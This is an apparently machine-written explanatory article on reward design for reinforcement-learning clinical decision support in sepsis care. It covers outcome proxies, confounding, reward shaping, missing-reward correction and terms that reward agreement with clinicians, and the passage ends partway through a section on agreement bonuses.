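# Combining patient outcomes and agreement with clinicians in the reward for clinical decision support

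## How a system learns treatment advice from patient records

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information or advice about a patient as they decide what to do. Most systems that recommend treatments follow rules that physicians wrote from guidelines or best practice, as Liu, See and colleagues noted in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (2020). Newer systems learn what to advise from the records of past patients. Their designers define a numerical reward, and a training procedure searches for the treatment rule that maximizes it. Some of these systems are trained on an objective that scores both what happened to the patient and how closely the advice matches what clinicians prescribed. Designers include the second score because outcome records can mislead, and a system trained on outcomes alone may recommend dangerous treatment.

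Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, a family of techniques for learning sequences of decisions whose results arrive late. In *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare*, Frommeyer, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) reviewed 46 studies of personalised treatment from 2014 to 2024 and found that the number of studies rose sharply after 2020. Intensive care suits the method because its monitors and laboratory tests produce dense records. Within intensive care, researchers have repeatedly studied how much fluid and vasopressor to give a patient with sepsis.

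### Sepsis, four hours at a time

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's abnormal response to an infection. Clinicians give intravenous fluids to restore blood pressure, and if fluids are not enough, they add vasopressors, drugs that raise it. A patient who needs both is in septic shock, and *Artificial intelligence in health care* reports hospital mortality above 40% among these patients.

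Fluids and vasopressors both do harm in excess. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, cite evidence that up to two-thirds of sepsis patients develop fluid overload, which raises the risk of respiratory failure. They also cite evidence that high vasopressor doses are associated with higher mortality. Nobody has settled the right balance between the two treatments, so practice varies widely.

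The best-known system for this decision is the AI Clinician. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) divided each patient's stay into four-hour steps and treated each step as a new decision. Their design gives concrete examples of most of the field's terms.

The *state* is the information the system has about the patient at the time of a decision. The AI Clinician starts from 48 variables, including age, vital signs, laboratory values and the treatment so far. A clustering algorithm then assigns each set of values to one of 750 groups of similar patients, and the group number serves as the state. Many later systems skip the grouping and feed the measurements directly into a neural network.

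The *action* is the treatment for the next four hours. Komorowski and colleagues gave each drug five dose levels: zero, and four bins that each hold a quarter of the non-zero doses in the records.

| Level | Vasopressor (µg per kg per minute) | Intravenous fluid (mL per 4 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 1 | 0.001–0.08 | 1–50 |
| 2 | 0.08–0.22 | 50–180 |
| 3 | 0.22–0.45 | 180–530 |
| 4 | above 0.45 | above 530 |

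Five levels of one drug and five of the other make 25 combinations. This grid is still the usual choice, though the cut-offs between levels depend on the dataset. It leaves out antibiotics and every other treatment, and clinicians choose some combinations much more often than others. In the records used in *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, they gave neither drug about 25% of the time and no vasopressor about 85% of the time. Many of the 25 combinations therefore have very few records for any given kind of patient.

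A *policy* is a rule for choosing a treatment given the state. It can specify one treatment per state or assign a probability to each of the 25 treatments. The *clinician policy* is the estimated probability that clinicians give each treatment to patients with a given record. It combines the decisions of many clinicians, so it may not describe any one of them.

The *reward* in the AI Clinician is zero at every step until the end of the patient's record, then +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died. Other designs give rewards at earlier steps, based on organ function or blood tests.

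The *value estimate*, written Q(s, a), is the model's prediction of total future reward if a patient in state s gets treatment a now. It has to carry news of a death or a recovery back to decisions made days earlier. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, describe the standard way to do this, called Q-learning, which passes over the records again and again and corrects each estimate a little:

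Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward at this step, s′ is the patient's state four hours later, and the maximum runs over every treatment a′ available in that state. The step size α sets how large each correction is. The discount γ makes distant rewards count slightly less. At the AI Clinician's setting of 0.99, survival fourteen steps away is worth about 87 points instead of 100. On the first pass, only the last treatment before discharge or death gets a useful correction, and later passes spread the correction back through earlier treatments to admission. Komorowski and colleagues used a closely related procedure. They counted how often each treatment led from one state to another, then solved for the policy with the highest value in the resulting model.

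The system learns its policy from past records only, without treating new patients. This is called *offline reinforcement learning*. When a program learns a game by playing it and overrates a move, it plays the move, loses, and lowers its estimate. But a program that overrates a dose in a hospital database can't try that dose, so it gets no new result to correct its estimate.

### The MIMIC records

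Most of the sepsis studies use MIMIC, an open, anonymised collection of intensive-care records. Its third version, MIMIC-III, holds 61,532 admissions from 2001 to 2012 in six units of one Boston teaching hospital. Komorowski and colleagues trained their system on 17,083 of its sepsis admissions and tested it on 79,073 more from 128 other American hospitals. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, November 2026) still used MIMIC-III, with the same kind of 25-action grid. Others use the newer MIMIC-IV, including *medR* (2026), which also keeps the grid.

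A shared database makes results easier to compare, but studies that use it can still differ in which patients they include and how they count deaths. Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, reran the AI Clinician's public code and got 20,090 admissions, where the original had 17,083. The cohort in *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) has 19,611 patients. Its mortality is just above 9% because the study counts deaths within 48 hours of the last observation, whereas Komorowski and colleagues counted deaths within 90 days and found 18.9%. A clinician policy estimated from MIMIC-III describes how one hospital's doctors practiced between 2001 and 2012, so an agreement term built on it rewards similarity to those doctors.

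### Why neither signal is enough

A system trained on outcomes alone learns only from what happened after the treatment each patient received, because the records don't show what would have happened under the other 24. This is tolerable for common treatments, since many similar patients received each of them. For rare treatments, the value estimate depends on a few cases or on a neural network's extrapolation from neighbouring cells. The maximum in the formula above then selects the treatment with the highest estimate, which is often the estimate with the most error. Pei and colleagues likewise point out that maximising value favours treatments that the records cannot verify.

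Ji and colleagues found a clear example of this in their replication. One state occurred 632 times in the training data, and its patients had mostly normal measurements. Clinicians' most common choice, made 161 times, was 30 mL of fluid (roughly enough to keep a drip line open) and no vasopressor. The learned policy recommended 848 mL and a substantial vasopressor dose, a combination clinicians had chosen 6 times. Chance can produce such a recommendation. If six patients each have an 81% chance of surviving, about the average in these data, all six will survive 28% of the time. With two dozen treatments to compare in each of 750 states, some rare treatment will look perfect in many of them.

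The other problem is *confounding*, which more data would not fix. It is a distortion that arises when something that affects the outcome also influences who gets the treatment. Sicker patients receive more vasopressor and also die more often, so the drug can look harmful in the records even when it saves lives.

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues trained a standard algorithm on the sepsis data and found that it tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died. The records held almost no one that sick who went untreated, so they showed no bad results from minimal treatment. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues traced a similar bias to the way patients are grouped into states. When a state includes both patients in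 shock and patients not in shock, the healthier ones do better on less treatment, and the algorithm attributes their better outcomes to the lower dose. Making each state more uniform reduced this bias but could not remove the effect of causes that nobody recorded.

A *contraindication* is a condition, allergy or other drug that makes a treatment unsafe for a particular patient. For example, fluid in the lungs is a reason to avoid giving large volumes of intravenous fluid, even if the average patient in the same state does well on them.

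The patient whom Ji and colleagues examined in the 848 mL state was in this position. She was recovering from heart surgery, and radiology notes about 12 hours into her stay had recorded signs of fluid in the lungs. Her doctors were giving her drugs to remove fluid, but the policy would have restarted fluids. The AI Clinician's 48 variables do not include the free-text notes that contained this warning.

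An alternative is *behaviour cloning*, which trains a model only to predict what clinicians did. The model seldom proposes unusual treatments, because they are rare in the records it copies. But training does not use outcomes, so a dose given before a death counts the same as one given before a recovery. If clinicians habitually give too much fluid, the model will too. Even if the model closely matches clinicians' doses, it may not have learned the reasons for them. According to *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026), the standard measures of imitation cannot detect whether a policy follows clinical principles.

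### The two-term objective

The compromise is to train on both signals at once. In its general form, training looks for the policy π that makes this number largest:

J(π) = (1 − w) · Outcome(π) + w · Agreement(π)

The *outcome term* scores what happened to patients, usually through the value estimate. The *agreement term* scores how closely the policy matches what clinicians prescribed, for instance by the probability it gives to the treatment the clinician chose. The *mixing weight* w lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the system learns only from the outcome term, and at 1 it learns only from the agreement term, which is behaviour cloning.

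The state from the replication can illustrate the effect of w, the weight on agreement, using invented treatment values. Both terms are on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model's values are 0.70 for the common treatment and 0.85 for the rare one. Agreement is the share of cases in which clinicians chose each treatment, which is 161 of 632 (0.25) for the common one and 6 of 632 (0.01) for the rare one. The rare treatment scores higher when w is 0, but the common one overtakes it when w is about 0.38 and leads by 0.48 to 0.43 when w is 0.5.

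The agreement term penalises every departure from usual practice, and no value of w can separate the good departures from the bad. The sum is the same whether the 0.85 came from six lucky patients or from a real improvement that only a few doctors had noticed. The term also protects against contraindications only indirectly, to the extent that clinicians avoided the unsafe treatment in patients whose records the model cannot distinguish. It would have helped the woman with fluid in her lungs because doctors rarely gave large volumes of fluid to patients in her state. In a state where they often did, the same term would have favoured giving large volumes.

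### How the problem arose

Researchers were worried about advice that strays from clinical practice slightly before the AI Clinician appeared. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) applied deep reinforcement learning to sepsis in *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*. In July 2018, Wang, He and colleagues (2018) objected in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Neural Network for Dynamic Treatment Recommendation* that such methods could recommend treatments obviously different from doctors' prescriptions, at high risk to patients. To address this, they applied the weighted sum described above to whole prescriptions in MIMIC-III.

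Overlap with the doctors is the number of drug categories on both the system's and the doctor's lists, divided by the number on either. An outcome-only method scored 0.109, and the system that combined outcomes with agreement scored 0.563. The two systems also differ in design, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to the agreement term. A fairer comparison in the same experiment added doctors' prescriptions to the outcome-only method, which raised its overlap to 0.206. Estimated mortality fell only slightly, from 20.3% to 19.8%.

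The AI Clinician appeared later that year and drew far more attention. On average, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians gave. Patients in the test hospitals received vasopressors 17% of the time, and would have received them 30% of the time under the system's advice. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the recommended ones. This is encouraging, but confounding could produce the same pattern if the patients who are hardest to save are also those whose treatment departs most from any rule.

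Komorowski and colleagues had no agreement term in their reward, but they excluded transitions that occurred fewer than five times in the training data, so that the policy chose among treatments clinicians had used. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied to critics that the work was a proof of concept, far from ready for use as a medical device. They also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of clinicians had taken the recommended action.

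That leaves 237 states, nearly a third, in which at most one clinician in twenty had done what the system advised. The case that Ji and colleagues found the following year was one of these. The advised treatment occurred six times in 632, just above a cut-off of five. A minimum count removes treatments that almost nobody has tried but treats the rest equally, whereas an agreement term still favours the more common ones.

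Researchers now routinely measure how far a learned policy departs from clinical practice. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues reported, with 99% confidence, that 69.9% of clinicians' actions were suboptimal according to their outcome-trained policy. Intensive-care doctors are unlikely to be wrong that often, and the 99% figure accounts only for sampling error, not confounding. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) lists agreement with clinicians as a separate category of results, alongside policy quality and safety.

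## Choosing and measuring the patient outcome

Training on outcomes requires expressing each patient's outcome as a number. Survival is the obvious choice, but it is known late and doesn't measure how well the survivors are. Many designs therefore use an *outcome proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the patient's health such as a blood test or an organ-failure score. Training pushes the proxy in the rewarded direction whether or not the patient benefits. Rewarding agreement with clinicians limits this effect, but the proxy still drives any departures from usual practice.

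### What each measure leaves out

| Measure | What it captures | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Whether the patient lived | Once, at discharge or up to 90 days later |
| SOFA score | Failure in six organ systems, 0 to 4 points each | Every few hours, from several tests |
| Lactate | A substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen | When a clinician orders the test |
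| Mean arterial pressure | Whether blood reaches the organs with enough force | Minute by minute |
| Glucose in range | The share of readings between two limits | Every few minutes with a sensor |
| Length of stay | Speed of recovery | Once, at discharge |
| Cure | Whether the disease has gone | Once, after treatment ends |

Survival is hard to fake, but the designer has to decide when to measure it. *medR* counts deaths up to discharge from intensive care, on the grounds that a system should be judged only on what it controls. A 90-day reward could penalize the discharge of a stable patient who dies 60 days later. But with the earlier cut-off, a patient who leaves intensive care alive and dies on the ward the next day counts as a success. A survival reward also treats all survivors alike, though they may differ greatly in complications and long-term prognosis, as *Learning Preference-Based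 Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) points out.

The cardiovascular part of the SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) score counts the vasopressor dose as a sign of illness, so stopping the drug can improve the score while putting the patient in more danger. A patient on more than 0.1 µg per kg per minute of norepinephrine, the usual vasopressor, gets the maximum of 4 points. If the team stops the drug and the mean arterial pressure falls to 60 mmHg, the patient gets 1 point. A reward for falling SOFA can therefore train a policy to withhold vasopressors.

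SOFA also predicts imminent death only moderately well. *Deep Normed Embeddings for Patient Representation* (Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues, 2022) tested how well it separated the records of patients within 12 hours of death from all other records. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SOFA scored 0.72. The paper's own risk score, trained on MIMIC-III, scored 0.85.

With blood pressure the bias runs the other way, because vasopressors raise it directly by narrowing the blood vessels. A policy can reach the target pressure with high doses while the organs do no better. Drudi, Mollura and Barbieri (2023), in *Analysis of Reward Formulation Based on Mean Arterial Pressure in Reinforcement Learning*, trained one policy on 90-day survival alone. They trained another with an added penalty whenever mean pressure was below 65 mmHg, equal to the shortfall. The penalty changed the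 advice for patients with low pressure:

| Advice when pressure was low | Survival reward | Survival reward and pressure penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No fluid | 5.5% | 27.8% |
| Vasopressor at 0.08–0.20 µg per kg per minute | 39.2% | 13.7% |
| Vasopressor at 0.20–0.45 | 12.6% | 23% |
| Vasopressor above 0.45 | 8.6% | 13.7% |

Clinicians gave these patients no vasopressor 67.3% of the time. Drudi and colleagues favour the pressure-trained policy because the lower confidence bound on its estimated value was higher (88.6 against 86.0). But they scored each policy on its own reward. The pressure penalty can only subtract points, so the pressure-trained policy would score at least 88.6 on survival alone. This is odd because the policy trained only on survival is, by construction, the best for survival in the model fitted to the training records. The gap more likely reflects error in the model or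 the estimate than better treatment.

Lactate has a similar weakness. Epinephrine, another vasopressor, can raise lactate while the circulation is improving, so a reward based on lactate penalizes the drug. The standard action grid converts all vasopressor doses to one scale, so the penalty also applies to the other vasopressors.

For people with diabetes, the usual target glucose range is 70 to 180 mg/dL, and the share of readings in range counts every reading outside it equally. With a reading every 15 minutes, half an hour at a dangerous 40 mg/dL puts only two of the day's 96 readings out of range. A policy that doses insulin aggressively can more than offset those two by bringing mildly high readings into range.

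Length of stay has the most obvious flaw, because a patient who dies on the second day has a short stay. Tan and colleagues avoid this by using *organ support-free days*, the number of days in the first week on which the patient was alive without a vasopressor, ventilator or dialysis. An early death therefore scores badly. A policy could still raise the score by withholding support from a patient who needs it, provided that the patient survives.

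When a disease can be cured, cure is the outcome closest to what the patient wants. *The Helicobacter pylori AI-clinician harnesses artificial intelligence* (Higgins, Nyssen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system trained on 38,049 European patients with *H. pylori*, a stomach bacterium that causes ulcers and cancer. Treatment cleared the infection in 94.1% of the 2,988 patients whose prescription matched the system's advice, and in 88.1% of the rest. The two groups may differ in other ways, such as the local rate of antibiotic resistance. In a separate set of 7,186 patients, only 128 prescriptions matched, with a success rate of 92.8%.

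Even a reward for cure omits side effects and unnecessary antibiotic use, so a policy can increase its reward by choosing a longer course that is only slightly more likely to succeed. In the *H. pylori* system, the average value estimate was 0.88 for 14-day courses, 0.89 for 10-day and 0.85 for 7-day.

### Final rewards and frequent ones

Sepsis studies often use records that run from 24 hours before the illness begins to 48 hours after. Divided into four-hour steps, each record holds up to 18 treatment decisions but only one survival result, which researchers call a *sparse* reward. This makes it hard to tell which decisions deserve credit or blame, especially since survival also depends on the patient's condition and on luck.

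A *dense* reward gives a score at every step. Tan and colleagues describe a common version, which they used for comparison:

r = c₀ · tanh(number of failing organs) + c₁ · (change in SOFA) + c₂ · tanh(change in lactate) + final survival reward

The coefficients are negative, so the reward falls when organs are failing, when SOFA rises and when lactate rises. The tanh function compresses large values towards 1, which prevents one extreme reading from dominating but also shrinks differences that matter. One failing organ gives 0.76, two give 0.96 and six give almost exactly 1, so this term barely distinguishes a patient with two failing organs from one with six.

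Dense rewards speed up learning, but they can conflict with the real goal. If every stable step earns a bonus, a policy can score well by keeping a patient stable but never ready for discharge. *medR* reports signs of this in rewards that add stability bonuses to a survival reward.

### Potential-based shaping

There is a way to add intermediate rewards without changing which policy is best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved this in 1999, in a theorem that *medR* restates. The designer picks any function Φ(s), called the *potential*, that scores how good a patient's state looks. At each step, training adds this amount to the original reward:

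F(s, a, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The symbols mean the same as in the Q-learning formula. A policy that is best for the original reward is also best for the new one, whichever potential is used.

A two-step example with invented numbers shows why. The patient's potential is 10 at the start and zero at the end, and the discount is 0.9. Plan A makes the patient look much better halfway through (potential 30) but leads to a final reward of 60, while Plan B makes the patient look worse at that point (potential 5) but leads to a final reward of 80.

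| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Final reward only | 0.9 × 60 = 54 | 0.9 × 80 = 72 |
| Shaped reward, step 1 | 0.9 × 30 − 10 = 17 | 0.9 × 5 − 10 = −5.5 |
| Shaped reward, step 2 | 60 − 30 = 30 | 80 − 5 = 75 |
| Shaped total | 17 + 0.9 × 30 = 44 | −5.5 + 0.9 × 75 = 62 |
| Halfway potential paid as a plain bonus | 30 + 54 = 84 | 5 + 72 = 77 |

Plan B scores 18 points higher than the other plan with or without shaping. Shaping adds the halfway potential at step 1 and subtracts it at step 2, so the only lasting change is that both plans lose the starting potential of 10. A plain bonus is never subtracted, and it gives the worse plan the higher score.

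For the theorem to hold, the potential has to be zero at the end of every stay. Otherwise, the leftover potential can favour one ending over another. The theorem also covers only the best possible policy, so a system trained on limited records may settle on a different policy with shaping than without it. Shaping preserves any fault in the original reward. If that reward counts SOFA points, the best policy under it may still withhold vasopressors.

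### How the reward changes the advice

Nanayakkara and colleagues used their risk score to see how much the choice of reward matters. The score, d(s), runs from about 0 for a patient in ideal health to 1 for one at the point of death. They trained sepsis policies with three rewards: one given only at the end, and two that also rewarded a fall in risk at each step.

| Reward | Share of states with no treatment recommended |
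|---|---|
| Final reward only | 52.68% |
| With a small reward for falling risk | 18.33% |
| With a reward ten times larger, and a penalty for high risk | 28.61% |
| Clinicians' actual practice | 27.78% |

These figures come from averaging the recommendations of several networks. Averaging the value estimates before choosing treatments raised the share under the final reward alone to 65.00%, and the other two shares to 26.40% and 32.16%.

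The small reward is 0.375 × (d(s) − d(s′)), which is almost the shaping formula. Over a whole stay it can add at most 0.375 points, while a death subtracts 15. It can hardly change which policy is best, yet the share of untreated states fell by two-thirds. Some of the fall may come from the final reward, which in the versions with intermediate rewards was smaller for survivors who left at higher risk. The rest probably comes from the training itself. With one outcome for so many decisions, the records may support several quite different policies about equally well, and a slight change in the reward or the averaging is enough to change which one training produces.

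A policy can withhold treatment at a rate close to the clinicians' 27.78% and still be wrong, since it may leave different patients untreated. Nanayakkara and colleagues claim only that the policies with intermediate rewards look more consistent with medical knowledge, not that they are better.

Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, went further and attached a death rate to each reward. They compared seven rewards on 14,012 patients from MIMIC-III. Each reward scored hourly changes in one or more of three pairs of measurements:

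- SOFA and qSOFA, a quick bedside version of it
- mean arterial pressure and lactate
- blood oxygen and prothrombin time (how long blood takes to clot), which their analysis of the records had picked out as most important for mortality

An algorithm set the weight of each measurement by inferring it from clinicians' own treatment choices.

| Measurements in the reward | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|
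| Pressure and lactate | 17.2% |
| Oxygen and clotting | 14.7% |
| SOFA and qSOFA | 14.5% |
| SOFA, qSOFA, pressure and lactate | 14.1% |
| SOFA, qSOFA, oxygen and clotting | 13.9% |
| All six | 12.2% |
| Pressure, lactate, oxygen and clotting | 11.3% |
| Clinicians' actual practice | 14.5% |

Adding oxygen and clotting to the worst reward produced the best one, but the death rates used to compare them were estimated rather than observed. Yu and Huang estimated the average reward that each policy would earn, then read a death rate off a curve that linked value estimates to deaths in past records. They appear to have used one curve for all seven rewards, although a point of reward means something different in each. If so, a reward whose values simply run higher would get a lower estimated death rate.

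In the printed definitions, the lactate term increases when lactate rises and the clotting term increases when clotting slows. Both changes are usually bad for the patient, so the rewards make clinical sense only if the algorithm gave these terms negative weights, which a reviewer would want to check. The comparison is good evidence that the choice of proxy can change the result by several points, but weak evidence that any of these policies would save lives.

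### When the reward itself is missing

A dense reward needs a measurement at every step, but hospital records have gaps. Clinicians order a lactate test when they are worried, for example, so sicker patients have more complete rewards than patients who are recovering.

Suppose the reward is +1 when lactate falls and −1 when it rises. Of 200 patients on a treatment, 100 improve and 100 get worse, so the true average reward is zero. Staff test 90 of the patients who are getting worse but only 30 of those who are improving. The recorded average is (30 − 90) / 120, or −0.5. The treatment looks harmful because most of the patients who improved were well enough to skip the test.

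The usual way to fill in missing measurements is to copy the last value forward until a new one arrives, which records any unmeasured change as zero. *medR* also tracks the age of each reading and gives less weight to older ones. In its sample sepsis reward, a reading loses about 63% of its weight in six hours. This helps with stale values but doesn't correct for which patients get tested.

Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, address the harder case, in which the chance of recording a reward depends on the reward itself. Statisticians call such data *missing not at random*. The method uses the patient's next state as a clue to the missing reward, and it works in three steps:

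1. Among patients with a recorded reward, find a function b of the current state, the treatment and the next state whose average equals the reward, for every value of the reward. The paper calls it a *bridge function*.
2. Where the reward is missing, use b in its place.
3. Work backwards from the last step to the first, as in ordinary value estimation, to get the value of the policy.

Suppose that, among the 200 patients, 80% of those who improve are stable at the next step, four hours later, compared with 30% of those who get worse. The bridge function then has to be 1.8 for a stable next state and −2.2 for an unstable one, because 0.8 × 1.8 − 0.2 × 2.2 = 1 and 0.3 × 1.8 − 0.7 × 2.2 = −1. Of the 80 untested patients, 70 improved and 10 got worse. At the next step, 59 of the 80 are stable and 21 are not, so their filled-in rewards add up to 59 × 1.8 − 21 × 2.2 = 60. The recorded rewards add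 up to −60, so the total is zero, which is correct. This calculation doesn't require knowing why staff skipped the tests.

The method depends on these assumptions:

- Given the current state, the treatment and the reward, whether staff recorded the reward has no further connection with what happens next.
- The next state carries information about the reward. If 80% of both groups were stable four hours later, no bridge function would exist.
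- The next state varies enough to separate all the possible values of the reward. With five reward levels, a next state that is only "stable" or "unstable" is too coarse.
- Every combination of state, treatment and reward has some chance of being recorded and some chance of being missed.

The first assumption is the doubtful one in intensive care. A nurse may order a test because of a sign that isn't recorded, such as the patient's colour, and that sign may also predict how the patient does over the next few hours. The test result can also change the treatment, and so the patient's next state. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that unrecorded factors affecting which values are missing could bias the estimate. The method also assumes that the next state is recorded. If lactate is part of both the state and the reward, a skipped lactate test leaves both missing.

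They tested it on 13,943 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, with the fall in SOFA as the reward. The processed records had no missing rewards, so they deleted between 20% and 80% of the rewards, with the chance of deletion depending on the reward. Their estimates stayed close to the value from the full data, while the error of the other methods grew as more rewards went missing. This shows that the correction works when the gaps follow the assumed pattern, but they did not test whether real gaps follow it. The method also only evaluates an already trained policy, so a designer would need a further step to use it in training.

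### Writing the reward with a language model

*medR* tries to replace hand-picked proxies with a more systematic design. A language model reads summary statistics for each measurement and selects the ones to use, and clinicians check the list. The model then writes many candidate reward functions as computer code. Each has this form:

R = γ · Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) − λ · (dose given)

The potential Φ is high when measurements are near normal and recent, and it shrinks as the stay goes on. The dose term, weighted by λ, discourages heavy treatment that brings no extra benefit. A selection procedure compares candidate rewards on past records and selects those that rise with survival and stable organ function, rely on recent data, and favour improvement at low doses.

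The formula looks like potential-based shaping, but it has no underlying survival reward for the 1999 guarantee to preserve. The potentials still cancel from step to step, so the total reward for a stay is the discounted potential of the last recorded state, minus the starting potential and the dose costs. In the published sepsis example, the potential halves every 48 hours and the discount is 0.99 per hour. The discounted final potential is then 0.17 for a patient who dies at hour 24 with a health score of 0.3, but only 0.14 if the same patient is alive at hour 72 with a score of 0.8. Before dose costs, the early death therefore earns more reward. A designer could prevent this by setting the potential to zero at death. In the study's own sepsis data, however, the selected reward did track outcomes, with a correlation of 0.68 with a score that combined survival and steady SOFA.

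As printed, that combined score gives credit for each hour in which SOFA stays close to its starting value, so a large improvement loses as much credit as a large decline. The sample reward also includes both SOFA and blood pressure, although the language model's instructions are to exclude measurements that are direct proxies for treatment.

The researchers tested the approach on sepsis (7,501 patients), mechanical ventilation (2,168) and dialysis (857). They scored every policy with a reward that a different language model wrote, so the scores below are not death rates. Higher scores are better, and brackets show 95% intervals.

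| Policy | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | −54.50 | −56.94 | −87.61 |
| Survival reward only | −45.34 | −31.06 | −34.95 (−51.31 to −17.35) |
| Organ-function reward only | −13.12 (−14.03 to −12.24) | −24.97 (−26.47 to −23.59) | −38.97 |
| Reward written with GPT-4 | −12.37 (−13.12 to −11.63) | −18.96 (−20.77 to −17.13) | −34.73 (−52.70 to −16.53) |

The new reward clearly improves on simpler rewards only in ventilation. In sepsis its interval overlaps with that of a plain SOFA reward, and in dialysis it is practically tied with the survival reward. The large gap between clinicians and every trained policy also calls for caution, because clinicians were not trying to maximise a score that a language model generated afterwards.

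### Learning the reward from discharge summaries

Tan and colleagues derived a richer outcome from the discharge summary, which clinicians write when a patient leaves hospital. A language model used the summaries to score 25,370 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-IV from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means a rapid death that might have been avoidable, 2 a death after a long and largely irreversible decline, 3 survival with severe lasting harm, 4 partial recovery and 5 good recovery. The model also rated how informative each summary was about sepsis treatment, so that uninformative ones would count for less. Three clinicians scored 150 of the summaries, and the model agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with one another (0.910 against 0.917, where 1 is perfect agreement).

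A score for the whole stay is still a sparse reward. To spread it over the stay, the researchers trained a neural network on pairs of patients. The network gives each four-hour step a reward, and the total for a stay is R. The chance that stay i is better than stay j is then

P(i better than j) = exp(Rᵢ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ))

If the totals are 2 and 1, the chance is 73%. Training adjusts the step rewards until the stay with the better score in each pair has the higher total, and the margin is wider when the scores are further apart.

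The resulting reward correlates more strongly with recovery than the usual rewards do, but slightly less strongly with death. Its correlation with organ support-free days was 0.48, compared with 0.38 for a survival reward and 0.30 for the SOFA and lactate reward. Its correlation with death was −0.57, compared with −0.64 for the survival reward and −0.63 for the SOFA and lactate reward. When the researchers shuffled the scores among patients and trained again, the correlations nearly vanished, so they came from the summaries.

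They then trained a policy on each reward and measured how far clinicians' doses were from the doses that policy recommended. After adjustment for age, severity and other illnesses, patients whose treatment was one standard deviation further from the new policy had 0.84 fewer support-free days in the first week. This was the strongest link of any reward they tried, but the link with mortality was about the same as for the older rewards. The rewards ranked the same way in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam, though the effects were smaller.

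Tan and colleagues present these results as associations only. As with the AI Clinician, confounding could produce the same pattern, since the new policy recommends light treatment for most patients who are not very sick, and clinicians give heavier treatment to those of them who seem worrying. The study also reports that patients treated differently from the policy received more drugs, which follows almost automatically when the policy recommends low doses.

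Discharge summaries also bring clinicians' judgement into the outcome term. A doctor who believes in a treatment may describe its results more favourably, and whoever writes the summary already knows how the case ended. If the designer adds an agreement term, clinicians' judgement counts twice, and the mixing weight understates how much of the objective comes from clinicians.

### Keeping clinical outcomes out of the reward

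*Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an app that adjusts pelvic-floor exercises, drinking schedules and toilet timing for men who leak urine after prostate surgery. The reward deliberately excludes clinical outcomes. It combines how well the patient keeps to the programme and how many tasks he completes, with deductions for abrupt changes in the plan and for approaching preset safety limits. The researchers reasoned that recovery of continence is too slow, and varies too much between patients, to guide short-term adjustments. They kept leakage and symptom scores for evaluating the system afterwards.

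Sixteen men used the app for three months. The median number of leaks fell from 7 a day to 4, and leakage in a one-hour pad test fell from 8.5 g to 3.5 g. The study had no comparison group, and 11 of the men were within three months of surgery, when many would have improved anyway. Fan and colleagues therefore describe the results as exploratory.

Holding the outcome back gives the system no chance to exploit the measure used to evaluate it. But adherence is also a proxy, and a policy can increase its reward by recommending shorter exercise plans, which are easier to complete. Only the outcome data would reveal this, so someone has to keep checking them while the system is in use. The paper is also inconsistent about how strictly the outcome was kept out of the reward. It states that the reward contained no direct measure of leakage, yet in its worked example the penalties fall when leakage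 falls and rise when it does not.

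## Ways to reward agreement with clinicians

The agreement term can enter training at several points, and where it enters can change the resulting advice even if the records and weight stay the same. The table lists the five main forms. In it, r is the reward, π is the policy being trained and π_c is the clinician policy.

| Form | Formula | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Matching bonus | r + b · match | Favours treatments that match now and make later matches easier |
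| Supervised loss | (1 − w) · value − w · prediction error | Pulls each recommendation towards the recorded prescription |
| Divergence penalty | value − β · KL(π ‖ π_c) | Makes common treatments more or less likely according to their value |
| Two stages | Minimise prediction error, then maximise value | Starts from clinicians' practice and moves away from it |
| Inferred reward | Find an r that explains clinicians' choices | Pursues the goals that clinicians seem to have |

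### A bonus for each match

The simplest form adds a fixed bonus b to the reward whenever the treatment matches:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + b · m(s, a)

Here m is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In offline training, every treatment in the hospital records is one that a clinician gave, so comparing it with the clinician's choice always produces a match. The bonus is then the same at every step and rewards only a longer stay. For the bonus to work as intended, m must measure agreement with something else, such as clinicians' most common choice in that state or their probability of choosing each treatment.

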